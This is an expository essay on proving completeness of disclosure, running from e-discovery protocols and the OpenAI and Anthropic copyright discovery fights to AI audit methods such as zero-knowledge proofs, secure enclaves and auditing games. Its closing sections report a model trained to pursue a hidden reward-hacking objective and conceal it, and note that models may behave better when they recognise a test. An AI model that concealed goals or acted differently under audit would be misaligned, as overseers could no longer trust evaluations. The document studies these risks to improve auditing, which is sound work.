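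Judge Bates took the opposite approach on July 10, eight days after the Uber order, in a case about alleged kickbacks to companies that administer class-action settlements. The defendants argued that Rule 26(g) imposes no specific validation requirement. eDiscovery Today's *Court Agrees with Plaintiffs on Most Disputed Items* (2026) reports that he rejected this argument and required a validation process from the start, so that the recipient could be confident the production was "substantially complete". The plaintiffs did not have to show that anything had gone wrong. The rulings differ partly because Bates was setting terms for a future search, while Beeler was applying terms the parties had accepted three years earlier. This is a reason to settle access before the work begins.

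AI auditors and developers have to choose between the same two arrangements, access by right and access on suspicion. Requiring suspicion can work for a public model, because outsiders can test it and find failures themselves. It works badly for unreleased models and internal test results, where outsiders may see nothing suspicious. An auditor should have a right to a modest random sample of the developer's records, including tests the developer counted as passes, much as judges have ordered samples of chatbot conversations in copyright suits. The auditor and developer should also agree in advance which findings in that sample would entitle the auditor to inspect the training data or the model itself.

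## The critical points protocol: proving completeness with minimal disclosure

Judges have had no way to calculate how many irrelevant documents a party should show its opponent. Parker ordered samples totalling 400 in *Winfield*, Hixson ordered 300 in *FTC v. Uber*, and the Zelis protocol requires none. In *Classification Protocols with Minimal Disclosure*, Dong, Hartline and Vijayaraghavan (2022) treat this as the mathematical problem of finding the smallest set of irrelevant documents that would prove a production complete, and they solve it for an idealised lawsuit. Their procedure, the critical points protocol, also gives the producing party no reason to lie.

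### Five steps and a neutral party

The protocol needs a third party that both sides trust. This party holds the documents and does the calculations, but it never judges whether a document is responsive.

The protocol represents each document as a point whose coordinates might record how often each word appears in it. It assumes that some linear rule separates the responsive points from the rest. In two dimensions this rule is a straight line, and in one dimension it is a single cutoff.

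1. The producing party gives the third party every document and says which ones are responsive.
2. The third party checks whether any linear rule fits those labels. If none does, it sends the requesting party the whole collection and the protocol ends.
3. Otherwise, it sends the requesting party the documents claimed to be responsive, plus the "critical points", a particular set of documents claimed to be non-responsive.
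4. The requesting party labels what it receives. If the two sides disagree about a document, a court decides.
5. The third party works out which other documents could still be responsive, given the settled labels, and sends those too.

The last step uses what Dong, Hartline and Vijayaraghavan call the leak operator. Let A+ be the documents now confirmed as responsive and A− those confirmed as non-responsive. Then:

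Leak(A+, A−) = A− together with every document that some linear rule, consistent with A+ and A−, would mark responsive

The formula includes A− because the requesting party has already seen those documents.

A critical point is a document that the producing party labels non-responsive, but that a linear rule could label responsive while matching the producing party's labels on every other document. The requesting party has to read it because the other labels don't determine its label.

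### Ten documents on a line

Suppose a company has ten documents, numbered by their position on a line, and documents 7 to 10 are responsive. The table shows what happens if the company reports this honestly or lies in one of three ways.

| Company claims as responsive | Third party first sends | Settled labels | Requesting party ends up with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7, 8, 9, 10 (the truth) | 6 to 10 | 7 to 10 responsive, 6 not | 6 to 10 |
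| 8, 9, 10 (hides 7) | 7 to 10 | All four responsive | All ten |
| 7, 9, 10 (hides 8) | All ten | None needed | All ten |
| None | 1 and 10 | 10 responsive, 1 not | All ten |

If the company is honest, document 6 is the only critical point. A cutoff between 5 and 6 would make it responsive without changing any other label. No cutoff could change only document 3's label, because documents 4, 5 and 6 lie between it and the responsive ones. Once the requesting party agrees that 6 is non-responsive and 7 is responsive, the cutoff must fall between them. Documents 1 to 5 must then be non-responsive, so the requesting party never needs to see them.

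If the company hides document 7, that document becomes the critical point, so the third party sends it to the requesting party. The requesting party labels it responsive, and the court agrees. No document on the line is now confirmed as non-responsive. A rule that marks all ten documents as responsive therefore fits everything the two sides have settled, so the leak operator returns all ten. The company has failed to hide document 7 and has exposed six irrelevant documents instead of one.

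Hiding document 8 fails sooner, because no single cutoff can put 7 and 9 on one side and 8 on the other. If the company claims that nothing is responsive, documents 1 and 10 are both critical, since a cutoff could separate either end from the rest. The requesting party marks 10 as responsive and 1 as non-responsive, which leaves the labels of 2 to 9 undetermined, so the third party must send those too.

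### Why no protocol can show less

Dong, Hartline and Vijayaraghavan prove that the protocol has four properties when a linear rule separates responsive from non-responsive documents. The requesting party receives every responsive document. An honest producing party reveals as few non-responsive documents as possible. The required calculations can be done in a practical amount of time. Honesty is the producing party's best strategy, because lying can never reduce what the requesting party sees and may add to it.

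They also show that every protocol that always delivers all the responsive documents must reveal the critical points. In the example, suppose a protocol let the company withhold document 6. The requesting party would see the same things whether 6 was non-responsive or responsive but hidden, so in the second case it would miss a responsive document.

This supports the *Winfield* plaintiffs, who asked for documents just below the city's cutoff and got a random sample instead. The documents next to the cutoff are the ones to read if the aim is to prove that it is in the right place.

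For a large collection, the lawyers can run the protocol on a sample. The requesting party then trains a classifier on the responsive documents and critical points it received, and the third party applies that classifier to the rest of the collection. Dong, Hartline and Vijayaraghavan prove that a support vector machine, a standard method that places the boundary as far as possible from the nearest points on each side, produces the same classifier from these documents as from the whole labelled sample. The proof of completeness covers only the sample, so the classifier can still miss responsive documents elsewhere in the collection.

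### What the proof takes for granted

The first assumption is that the third party has every document. Dong, Hartline and Vijayaraghavan think this is easier to enforce than today's duty to hand over the responsive ones, because it involves no judgement. A lawyer who leaves out an email can't say it seemed irrelevant. They suggest that a company's email host could be the third party, or that the court could provide one. However, an email host would not hold messages on employees' own phones, and the protocol can't detect a document that the third party never received.

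The protocol also assumes that both sides can recognise a responsive document and that a court will settle any disagreement correctly. It has no penalty for a requesting party that disputes labels it knows to be right, so a real version would probably need one. An honest mistake by the producing party also has the same consequence as a lie. If a reviewer overlooks document 7, the company still has to reveal all ten.

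The third assumption, that a linear rule separates the classes, causes the most trouble. Real documents seldom divide this way. Describing each document in more detail makes a separating rule easier to find, but it also creates more critical points. With enough coordinates, a linear rule can fit almost any set of labels. The labels then remain separable after any single document's label is changed, so every non-responsive document is critical. This could easily happen with a sample of a few thousand documents described by hundreds of thousands of word counts.

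Dong, Hartline and Vijayaraghavan extend their theorem to kernel methods, which fit curved boundaries by mapping the documents into a space with more dimensions. The guarantee of minimal disclosure still holds, but the minimum can be very large. With the popular Gaussian kernel, some boundary fits any labelling of distinct documents, so the producing party would have to reveal them all.

### A version that tolerates mistakes

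*Error-Tolerant E-Discovery Protocols* (Dong, Hartline and colleagues, 2024) drops the assumption of perfect separation. Its protocol builds on continuous active learning, the method behind TAR 2.0. In each round, the classifier picks the 1,000 unread documents most likely to be responsive, and the producing party labels them. The third party then ranks the batch by score and finds the cutoff that best fits the labels.

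The requesting party then sees every document that the producing party labelled responsive or that scored above the cutoff. The third party goes through the rest in descending order of score, sending each with a probability that falls from 1 near the cutoff to a low value far from it. If the requesting party finds a document that the producing party wrongly labelled non-responsive, and the court agrees, the third party sends the whole batch.

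The number of documents shown depends on how cleanly the cutoff separates the batch. The following table gives the formula's results for 900 documents below the cutoff, using the experiments' settings, which allow a 1% chance that the check fails.

| Labels that the best cutoff gets wrong | Documents certain to be shown | Expected number shown, out of 900 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 51 |
| 5 | 55 | 209 |
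| 20 | 193 | 490 |

Dong and colleagues tested two versions of the protocol on a collection of 723,537 documents from the TREC 2009 exercise. They used two requests, one with 2,154 responsive documents and the other with 8,734. Their baseline was to show the opponent everything the lawyers review, which is the simplest way to avoid relying on the producing party's honesty.

The version just described had the same recall as the baseline and revealed up to 50% fewer non-responsive documents. In the second version, the producing party reports only a cutoff and labels only the documents above it. This lowered recall by at most 10% and disclosure of non-responsive documents by up to 75%. Even a 75% cut can leave thousands of non-responsive documents disclosed. For the first request, lawyers who reviewed 30,000 documents would show at least 27,800 non-responsive ones under the baseline, and about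 7,000 after the cut.

The results also depend on an honest producing party, because that is what Dong and colleagues simulated. Their guarantees against a dishonest one cover only a single batch on a single line, and they have no theorem for the full procedure, with its repeated rounds of training. If a batch has 50 responsive documents and the best cutoff makes five errors, the first version guarantees recall of at least 90% in that batch with 99% probability, while the second guarantees only 70%.

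A dishonest party's best chance is to hide a responsive document that scores far below the cutoff. In a batch that otherwise separates cleanly, a document 500 places below the cutoff has less than a 2% chance of reaching the requesting party. If it did, the producing party would have to reveal the rest of the batch, but a company might risk revealing 900 routine emails to hide one disastrous one. The theorem on honesty assumes that exposing the irrelevant documents would hurt the producing party more than hiding the responsive ones would help it. This is doubtful in a lawsuit where a few emails decide the outcome, and the threat of sanctions would have to provide the remaining deterrence.

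Disclosure probably can't fall much further. Dong and colleagues ran the original protocol on artificial data that a linear rule could separate perfectly, with 100 coordinates per point and about 20 non-responsive points for each responsive one. Even on this data, about 7% of the non-responsive points were critical. At 30,000 points, that means disclosing about 2,000 non-responsive documents to prove that no responsive documents are missing from a set of about 1,400. They couldn't run the protocol on the TREC documents because it required too much computation.

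### When the checker has its own data

Computer scientists have also studied how to check a model that someone else has trained. In *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning*, Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues (2021) consider a verifier who receives a model from an untrusted "prover". The prover claims that the model is nearly as good as any model of its type could be. The verifier asks questions, checks the answers against its own labelled examples, and accepts or rejects the model.

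Measuring the model's error rate is easy with labelled examples. It is harder to confirm that no other model of the same type would do much better. Goldwasser and colleagues found that for some kinds of model, the prover's help lets the verifier confirm this with far fewer examples than training a model would take, but for another kind, checking takes almost as many examples as training.

A requesting party can't use this method, because it has no labelled examples except those its opponent provides. Dong, Hartline and Vijayaraghavan call this the big difference between the two problems. A chatbot auditor is closer to the verifier's position, since it can write new questions and grade the answers. But when the auditor wants to know whether the developer has disclosed all its failed safety tests, it is in the requesting party's position.

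The verifier also does not have to trust the prover. This is attractive for AI audits, where there may be no neutral party to hold both the model and the test. Two recent lines of work try to replace the neutral party, one with cryptography and the other with secure hardware.

### A proof that hides the model

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses one to prove how a language model scored on an auditor's test while keeping the model's weights secret.

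The auditor first chooses a measure, such as how well the model predicts certain text, and the range of scores that would count as a pass. The developer then sends a commitment, a short string calculated from the weights. The string reveals nothing about the weights, but the developer can't later claim that it came from different ones. The auditor chooses the test passages only after receiving the commitment. The developer runs the model on them and returns the score, with a proof that the committed weights produced it. The developer can't train the model to pass because the weights are fixed before it sees the passages.

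For models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, producing the proof took 41 to 59 seconds on one Nvidia A100 chip, and the auditor could check it in under half a second. At 13 billion parameters, producing the proof took 131 seconds. The developer must also commit to each model once, which takes two to four minutes for the smaller models and about half an hour at 13 billion parameters. Liang and colleagues got these times by adding up separate measurements of each model's components on artificial inputs, so a complete audit might take longer.

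Each proving time is for one passage of 512 tokens, or a few hundred words. At 131 seconds per passage, proving 10,000 passages on one chip, one after another, would take about 15 days. That is practical for an audit, though the largest commercial models have far more than 13 billion parameters. Proving how a model was trained would take much longer. Liang and colleagues cite an earlier system that needed about 15 minutes to prove a single training step for an image classifier with 10 million parameters.

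The proof can show how likely the model is to give a particular refusal to a particular request. An auditor would also want to know whether the request was a good test and whether the public version of the model uses the same weights, but the proof can't show either. Liang and colleagues warn against reading the certificate as a broader guarantee of safety. The developer also sees the test passages, so the auditor needs new ones each time.

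### A locked room on a chip

A secure enclave can serve as the third party in the critical points protocol and hide the test as well as the model. An enclave is a protected area of a computer that encrypts its memory so that even the machine's owner can't read it. The chip also signs a fingerprint of the software running inside. Each side checks the fingerprint, sends in its secrets encrypted, and receives only the agreed results.

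In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced a pilot in which outside evaluators tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a proprietary Google model, on secret questions. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes the tests. AVERI, an AI auditing nonprofit, used unreleased prompts on subjects such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI safety institute used its own prompts about harmful content in a local context. OpenMined, the nonprofit that wrote the software coordinating the exchange, reports in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that the evaluators could not see the weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or the responses.

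Encryption added little computing overhead. Trask and colleagues put it below 5%, citing Nvidia's figures. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports 1% to 3% on newer chips with well-configured software, and 30% to 40% with standard settings. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a company in the field, but a low figure is plausible because encryption doesn't slow the chip's own calculations. Trask and colleagues say that legal agreements and code review are now the main bottleneck. The pilot used a model that fits on one chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, and larger models will need secure connections between many chips.

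An enclave normally protects its users unless the cloud company and the chip maker conspire against them. In the pilot, Google owned both the model and the cloud, and its services signed and verified the report on what software was running. Some of Gemini's code also stayed secret, so AVERI could not rule out that this code would copy the prompts. AVERI knew this and went ahead. The evaluators still had to trust Google to some extent, but they were better protected than if they had sent the prompts to Google's ordinary service.

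In e-discovery, the producing party usually labels documents that its opponent can't see. AVERI's staff graded the responses, which reverses these roles, so the developer would have to accept grades for answers it couldn't read. The enclave can do the third party's calculations, but it can't resolve disputes as a court would. If Google thought that AVERI had marked a harmless answer as dangerous, someone would have to reveal the prompt or find a neutral person to read it.

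A developer could also submit one model for the audit and offer the public another. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) address this in *Attestable Audits* by running the public model in an enclave too, so that each user can check that it is the one the auditor tested. Their prototype ran a compressed version of Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters on ordinary processors. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $0.12 for the uncompressed model on a graphics chip, and was about 100 times slower. Most of this difference came from the ordinary processors, so enclaves on graphics chips should reduce it greatly.

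### What a general-purpose model breaks

The critical points protocol starts with a complete collection of documents. A general-purpose model has no such collection, because users can type endless prompts and the model can answer the same prompt differently each time. A neutral party could hold a copy of the model's weights, but not every answer the model might produce.

The linear rule is an even bigger problem. In the example, reading document 6 settles the labels of documents 1 to 5 because a single cutoff divides the line. Nobody knows of a comparable rule for a language model's behaviour. A model may refuse both a blunt request for a bomb recipe and a subtler one, then comply when someone puts the request in a poem or an obscure language, so the refusals don't rule out that failure. If an auditor allows for every pattern of behaviour the model might have, every untested prompt becomes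 a critical point.

Documents also stay the same when a lawyer inspects them, but a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave better than usual. A commitment or an enclave can prove which weights gave an answer, but not that those weights would give the same answer to an ordinary user.

The protocol relies on a court to settle disputed labels. A judge can usually decide from the written request whether an email is responsive. AI developers and auditors may disagree about whether an answer gives dangerous help with a virus, and they have no equivalent judge.

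The protocol suits a developer's records better than it suits the model. For example, a developer that has graded 50,000 test answers for safety could give them all to a neutral party before the audit begins. The auditor would read the answers the developer marked as failures and the passes closest to failing. The auditor should also read a random sample of the other passes, because a serious mistake may be far from the borderline.

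## The OpenAI and Anthropic copyright cases: opponents inspect a general-purpose model

The copyright suits against OpenAI and Anthropic are about an AI model itself, whereas in the earlier disputes a classifier only helped lawyers find evidence. The company that built the model also holds most of the evidence. Music publishers led by Concord sued Anthropic in October 2023 over song lyrics. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft that December, and the Daily News, the Intercept, Ziff Davis and others brought similar cases. The plaintiffs wanted to know whether the companies had trained on their work and how often the chatbots "regurgitated" it, or reproduced it nearly word for word.

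### One room in San Francisco

At a hearing in September 2024, OpenAI told Magistrate Judge Ona Wang that it had no efficient way to search its training data for the newspapers' articles. It offered to let the plaintiffs search the data themselves, on laptops it would supply in a single room in San Francisco. Wang described this as "a very, very tightly controlled environment" and ordered OpenAI to set it up. This account comes from a July 2026 motion for sanctions by the newspapers and magazines, which call themselves the News Plaintiffs (2026).

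The plaintiffs reported nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week. They said OpenAI had shut down searches in progress and refused to install some of the software they had sent ahead. eWeek's *OpenAI's Shocking Blunder* reports that OpenAI engineers then erased one of the two virtual machines the plaintiffs were using, on November 14, 2024, and that the plaintiffs had to redo weeks of searching. OpenAI disputes this in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*. It says the Times had asked for a change to the machine, that the change wiped the folder structure of a temporary drive the Times should not have been using for storage, and that no data was lost. On either account, the plaintiffs had to rerun searches because their work sat on a machine that OpenAI's engineers could alter.

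The two sides then spent three months negotiating searches that OpenAI would run itself. The plaintiffs now say the room was unnecessary. They allege that OpenAI had already built tools to search its training data for their articles, under an internal programme called Project Giraffe. They rely on testimony that an OpenAI employee, Vincent Monaco, gave in April 2026. Much of it is blacked out in the public version of their motion. OpenAI's lawyers had told Wang that Giraffe concerned a different but closely related question.

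These remain allegations, but Wang found that objections at Monaco's first deposition, and the resulting answers, had "impeded, delayed and frustrated" the questioning, and she ordered a second deposition. An inspector who has to rely on the owner's account of what its tools can do may spend months on a search that the owner could have run much faster.

### How many conversations with Claude

Searching training data shows what a model was trained on, but the plaintiffs needed records of users' conversations to find out what it produced. The music publishers were the first to get a ruling on how many records had to be handed over.

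In March 2025, Magistrate Judge Susan van Keulen ordered Anthropic to produce a "statistically significant sample" of prompts to its chatbot Claude and Claude's answers from a six-month period. Van Keulen (2025) also barred Anthropic from arguing later that the sample was unrepresentative, a useful term because Anthropic could otherwise easily have dismissed unfavorable results that way. The order left the sample size to the two sides, who failed to agree on one.

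They did agree on most of the arithmetic. Both accepted a 95% confidence level and, for the purpose of the calculation, an assumption that 0.006% of records, or six in 100,000, would involve lyrics. They differed over the margin of error, which they expressed as a percentage of that rate. For a rare event the usual formula is approximately:

records needed = 1.96² ÷ (expected rate × margin²)

| | Margin | Records | Lyric records expected | Likely range of the estimate, per 100,000 |
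|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 25% | 1 million | 60 | 4.5 to 7.5 |
| Court | about 11.3% | 5 million | 300 | 5.3 to 6.7 |
| Publishers | 5% | 24.5 million | 1,470 | 5.7 to 6.3 |

The publishers argued in the parties' *Joint Discovery Submission Regarding Dispute as to Sampling Protocol* (2025) that a sample of a million records would miss rare but important events, such as a founder of Anthropic using Claude to look for lyrics. They also objected to applying a single rate to many overlapping and partly subjective kinds of prompt. Anthropic replied that a larger sample would add work for little gain in accuracy. It also pointed out that the publishers had alleged "massive copyright infringement" by Claude's users but were now treating requests for lyrics as extremely rare.

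Anthropic had the stronger argument about the overall rate, since 60 examples would show whether lyric requests were common. The publishers were right about rare events, but even 24.5 million random records might not include a particular founder's chat, and a keyword search is a better way to find it. Anthropic also ran a keyword search and produced about 15,000 records that matched titles or lyrics from the 499 songs in the suit.

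In the *Order on Joint Discovery Submissions* (May 23, 2025), van Keulen chose five million. At the hearing, both sides' experts had accepted that any margin from 10% to 25% would be statistically valid, and 11.3% is near the strict end of that range. Anthropic's expert had also lost some credibility because Anthropic's lawyers had used Claude to format citations in the expert's declaration, and one citation gave a real article an invented title and authors. Van Keulen struck the paragraph with that citation and said the episode had affected her decision.

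The court required half the sample to come from September 22 to October 18, 2023, before the publishers' suit, and half from the five months after it. Anthropic had wanted every record to have an equal chance of selection. The court's design makes it easier to compare Claude before and after the suit, but the first period covers only 27 of the 183 days. Calculating a rate for the full six months therefore requires weighting each half by the number of records in its period. Each half would also have only about 150 lyric records, so its margin is nearer 16%.

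### From 1.4 billion conversations to 20 million

The dispute over ChatGPT's records began when the newspapers complained that OpenAI was deleting conversations that might contain their articles. On May 13, 2025, Wang ordered OpenAI to keep all the output logs it would otherwise delete, including chats that users had chosen to erase. The duty to keep new logs ended as of September 26, on conditions that the court approved on October 9 in a *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025).

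OpenAI says that the Times first demanded 1.4 billion conversations. The News Plaintiffs say they originally requested a sample of 120 million, from December 2022 to November 2024. OpenAI objected to the cost and proposed 20 million, citing the formula van Keulen had used. If ChatGPT's users asked for news articles as often as Claude's users were assumed to ask for lyrics, 20 million logs would contain about 1,200 examples and give a margin of error of under 6%. Using 120 million logs would reduce the margin only to 2.3%. The plaintiffs accepted 20 million as a first step and reserved the right to ask for more.

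The parties then disputed whether OpenAI had agreed to hand over the whole sample. OpenAI wanted to search it for text that matched the plaintiffs' work and produce only the conversations it found. In its *Memorandum of Law* (2025) of November 24, OpenAI argued that more than 99.99% of the conversations were irrelevant to the claim that ChatGPT's answers infringed, and that the plaintiffs conceded this. By that figure, fewer than 2,000 of the 20 million conversations could be relevant to that claim.

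The proposal resembles an ordinary keyword search in document review, and it would have exposed far fewer people. But the plaintiffs would have depended on OpenAI's choice of what counts as a match. A search for identical passages misses an article with a few words changed. The plaintiffs also could not have checked the search by reading a small random sample of the rejected logs, like the 300 documents that Uber had to give the FTC. If OpenAI's search had missed 1,000 infringing answers, a random sample of 300 logs would have had about a 1.5% chance of including any of them.

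### Wang's order and Stein's review

*Order* (Wang, 2025), issued on November 7, directed OpenAI to hand over all 20 million conversations after removing details that could identify users. Wang gave two main reasons. First, OpenAI had not explained why this process and the existing protective order, which restricts what the parties may do with each other's evidence, would not protect its users. Second, OpenAI had relied on *Concord* for the sample size without explaining why she should not also follow a later order in that case, which gave the publishers all five million records.

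OpenAI answered the second point in a letter to Wang of November 14|OpenAI (2025). It said that it had cited *Concord* in an argument about sample size, and that this did not settle whether the plaintiffs should receive every record. It also said that Anthropic had been willing to produce its records. That weakens *Concord* as a precedent, since a judge who approves what a party offers has not decided what an unwilling party must do.

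Wang refused to reconsider. According to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026), she thought conversations without the plaintiffs' articles could still be relevant to OpenAI's defence of fair use, the rule that permits some copying without the owner's consent. She listed three protections for users: the cut from tens of billions of logs to 20 million, the removal of identifying details, and the protective order. She also noted that OpenAI had spent months preparing the full sample, which made little sense if it never meant to hand the sample over.

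OpenAI appealed to the district judge, Sidney Stein, arguing in its updated *Memorandum of Law* (2025) of December 10 that disclosure on this scale could not be proportionate to the needs of the case. On January 5, 2026, Stein upheld Wang's orders as "neither clearly erroneous nor contrary to law", according to MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026). This test is deferential, like the one Carter used to uphold Peck in *Da Silva Moore*, so Stein did not have to agree that Wang had chosen the best method. He added that OpenAI had found no case requiring a court to order the least burdensome discovery possible.

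### Nineteen billion redactions

OpenAI had meanwhile produced the sample on December 15, 2025, with more than 19 billion redactions, after running the logs through an AI redaction tool with extra layers added. At a hearing in January, Wang calculated that this was over a thousand redactions per log and called the data "unusable". OpenAI produced a new version on January 22. The plaintiffs say it still hides some of their names and web domains, which makes it harder to search for their articles. News stories contain many names, so a tool that removes names from conversations will also damage the text the plaintiffs are looking for.

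The plaintiffs also say the sample is no longer random. OpenAI replaced more than a million of the selected conversations because it had deleted the originals, and another 731,402 because of what it called a processing error. Replacing records can bias a sample if the missing ones differ from the rest. The plaintiffs' expert concluded that they did, and that the final sample has too few conversations in which ChatGPT looked up web pages to answer a question, which is when it might have copied a newspaper's current stories.

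In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million more logs, all from before it installed a filter to block regurgitation, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). The plaintiffs say OpenAI had collected 78 million of these logs by June 2023. They also say OpenAI had already removed the personal details from those 78 million by August 2025, when it told the court that doing so for 20 million logs would take three to four weeks. In May 2026 OpenAI told the plaintiffs that the 78 million logs had been on the inspection machine since April 2025. If so, the plaintiffs had spent a year fighting for data they could already open, because nobody had told them what it was.

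In their July motion, the plaintiffs ask the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the 20 million logs and to treat as established that ChatGPT systematically regurgitated their work. OpenAI replied in August that the plaintiffs wanted to "rewrite history" and make an "end run around proving their case", as quoted in MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'* (2026). It said it had spent hundreds of hours and millions of dollars on discovery. Wang's remarks support the complaint about redactions but do not show that OpenAI meant to deceive anyone.

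### Twenty million conversations and no one asked

The ChatGPT users whose conversations were in the logs were not parties to the lawsuit. Techdirt's *Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats* (2025) objected that nobody had asked or notified them, and doubted that removing names would keep them anonymous. That doubt is reasonable, because someone who tells ChatGPT about a rare illness, a small town and a dispute with an employer may be recognisable without a name. Document review also exposes outsiders, but they are mostly people who wrote to a company about its business, whereas people tell a chatbot things they would not put in an email.

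OpenAI had compared its users to people whom the government had secretly wiretapped. Stein thought the users' privacy interests were weaker because they had given their words to OpenAI voluntarily. That does distinguish the two cases, but letting a company store a conversation does not amount to letting a newspaper's lawyers search it.

In a November letter to Wang, the News Plaintiffs (2025) called the privacy argument a pretext. OpenAI did have another reason for wanting its opponents to have fewer logs. This was bad for users, because the judge had reason to question the motives of the only party speaking for them. A lawyer appointed to represent users could have argued for narrower access without helping OpenAI's defence.

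The intrusion on privacy was probably smaller than it sounds. Reading all 20 million conversations at a minute each would take over 330,000 hours, so lawyers and experts have to search them by computer and will open few. OpenAI says its access controls are meant to stop the Times from copying or printing conversations that are not directly relevant. *Music Publishers Denied Anthropic User Info In AI Case* (Eslinger, 2025) reports that in *Concord*, van Keulen refused to give the publishers the names of people who had asked Claude for lyrics. The publishers could still count the requests.

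### What 24 examples can settle

In September 2026 OpenAI asked Stein to decide the newspapers' case without a trial. OpenAI's expert had searched the 20 million conversations and found 24 instances of verbatim regurgitation (0.00012%), according to PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case*. OpenAI could calculate that rate, and the plaintiffs could test it, only because both sides had the whole sample.

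Sampling works well for this question because the conversations have already happened, so there is a fixed collection to draw from. Testing each one is also fairly simple, since a computer can compare the answer with a newspaper's archive. If the sample is sound and the expert's definition of verbatim is fair, the true rate, allowing for sampling error, is probably between about 0.8 and 1.8 per million conversations. Over ten billion conversations, that would be roughly 8,000 to 18,000 cases of copying, which the newspapers can call thousands of infringements even if OpenAI calls the rate vanishingly rare.

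The rate also depends on the denominator. Most people never ask ChatGPT for a news article, so including their conversations about recipes and homework makes the percentage tiny. If fewer than 2,000 of the sampled conversations related to the plaintiffs' claims, as OpenAI's own argument implies, then 24 is more than 1.2% of the related conversations, over 10,000 times the rate for the whole sample. An auditor who wants to know how a model treats requests for help with a weapon needs to divide by the number of such requests. These may be so rare in ordinary traffic that a sample of millions contains only a handful.

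### What past conversations leave out

A sample of logs shows only how the versions of the model running at the time responded to what one set of users typed. The newspapers' case shows how quickly such a sample goes out of date. OpenAI's filter changed what ChatGPT would repeat, so the plaintiffs needed logs from before the filter was added. Web search gave ChatGPT a new way to copy articles. By the plaintiffs' account, the 88 million older logs contain no examples of this, so a larger sample of them would not have revealed it.

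A document collection does not change in this way. Lawyers who label a random 2,000 of a million emails as responsive or not can estimate how many of the other 998,000 are responsive. A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens could receive 10^50 different ten-token prompts. Nobody can draw a random sample of everything someone might ask, because there is no agreed way to say how likely each prompt is. The auditor may also care about many harms, from copied lyrics to advice on poisons, each with its own definition and disputes over borderline answers.

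Even a clean record of past use is weak evidence of what a determined person could make a model do. If a failure appeared in none of 20 million sampled conversations, its rate could still be as high as one in 6.7 million. A determined person may also try prompts that no ordinary user has thought of, and share one that works. Learning what a model can do requires writing and testing new prompts, as experimenters who audit models do.

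The music publishers' investigators had prompted Claude for lyrics, and the publishers produced the nearly 5,000 prompts and answers they relied on. Anthropic also wanted the prompts that had failed, arguing that a success means little if it took hundreds of attempts. In May 2025 van Keulen refused, because prompts written for a lawsuit are lawyers' protected work and Anthropic had asked for too much. By October it was clear that the publishers would use their successes to argue that Claude's safeguards did not work. She then ordered them to disclose how many of their own prompts were in the five-million sample, how many had produced lyrics and how many had failed. In November she extended the order to the 15,000 keyword matches, and in December she ordered the publishers to produce every prompt from their investigation after the suit began, "negative as well as positive", according to ChatGPT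 Is Eating the World's *Split decision* (2025).

That seems right, because a single success proves that the model can produce the lyrics, but judging how easily it does so requires knowing the number of attempts. The count also matters for the sample, since investigators' prompts look like ordinary use in the logs and could inflate the apparent demand for lyrics. In March 2026, OpenAI similarly asked for the prompts behind the examples in the Times' complaint.

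### Protective orders as structured access

These suits give AI auditors a working example of structured access. The plaintiffs could search all 20 million conversations but, according to OpenAI, could copy only what was relevant. In *Concord*, van Keulen matched the restrictions to the material. She let Anthropic mark prompts and answers "Confidential" and reserve its training datasets and most detailed usage figures for lawyers' eyes only, but she refused to let it put everything in the strictest category. An auditor's contract could copy these terms, and should name someone who can lift a restriction the developer has drawn too widely.

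The contract should also prevent the problems that arose in these cases. The developer should list the datasets and search tools it already has before anyone designs an inspection, and save a separate copy of each sample as soon as it is drawn. It should test its redactions on a few thousand records before running them on millions. The auditor needs storage that the developer's engineers cannot change, and should log all its prompts, including those that found nothing.

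## Auditing experiments that vary the auditor's access

In the copyright suits, nobody knew beforehand how often a chatbot had reproduced an article, so nobody could say how many cases a search had missed. Researchers can avoid this problem with an auditing game, in which they train a flaw into a model and ask auditors to find it without telling them what it is. Because the organisers know what the flaw is, they can measure how often auditors succeed and whether deeper access helps.

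### Four teams and one hidden objective

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues set the pattern for these games in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a variant of Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 to pursue an objective and then to conceal it. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a single motive behind the model's dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe, asking for tips and breaking coding conventions. The motive was a form of reward hacking, which means earning a high score in training by exploiting flaws in the scoring. To win, auditors had to identify this motive, not just individual habits. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams did so.

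So the game shows that people who don't know what is wrong with a model can sometimes find out, but it is much weaker evidence of how often they would. Three successes in four attempts are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate anywhere from 19% to 99%. A team with less access might also lose because it has less skill or worse luck, and four teams are too few to separate these causes. The same people can't play again, because they now know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* adds that it is nearly impossible to recruit enough expert auditors for good statistics. The teams also faced only one flaw, planted in one way, and later experiments showed that the way a flaw is planted matters a great deal.

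### Replaying the game with software

Anthropic replaced the human teams with an AI agent, which can start afresh as many times as needed. The agent found the hidden objective in 13% of single runs. It tended to fixate on its first hypothesis, so Anthropic ran many copies in parallel and combined their findings, which raised the rate to 42%. The key tools were a search of the training data and interpretability tools, which try to turn a model's internal activity into something a person can read. Anthropic had used this game while developing the agent, so the figures may overstate its ability.

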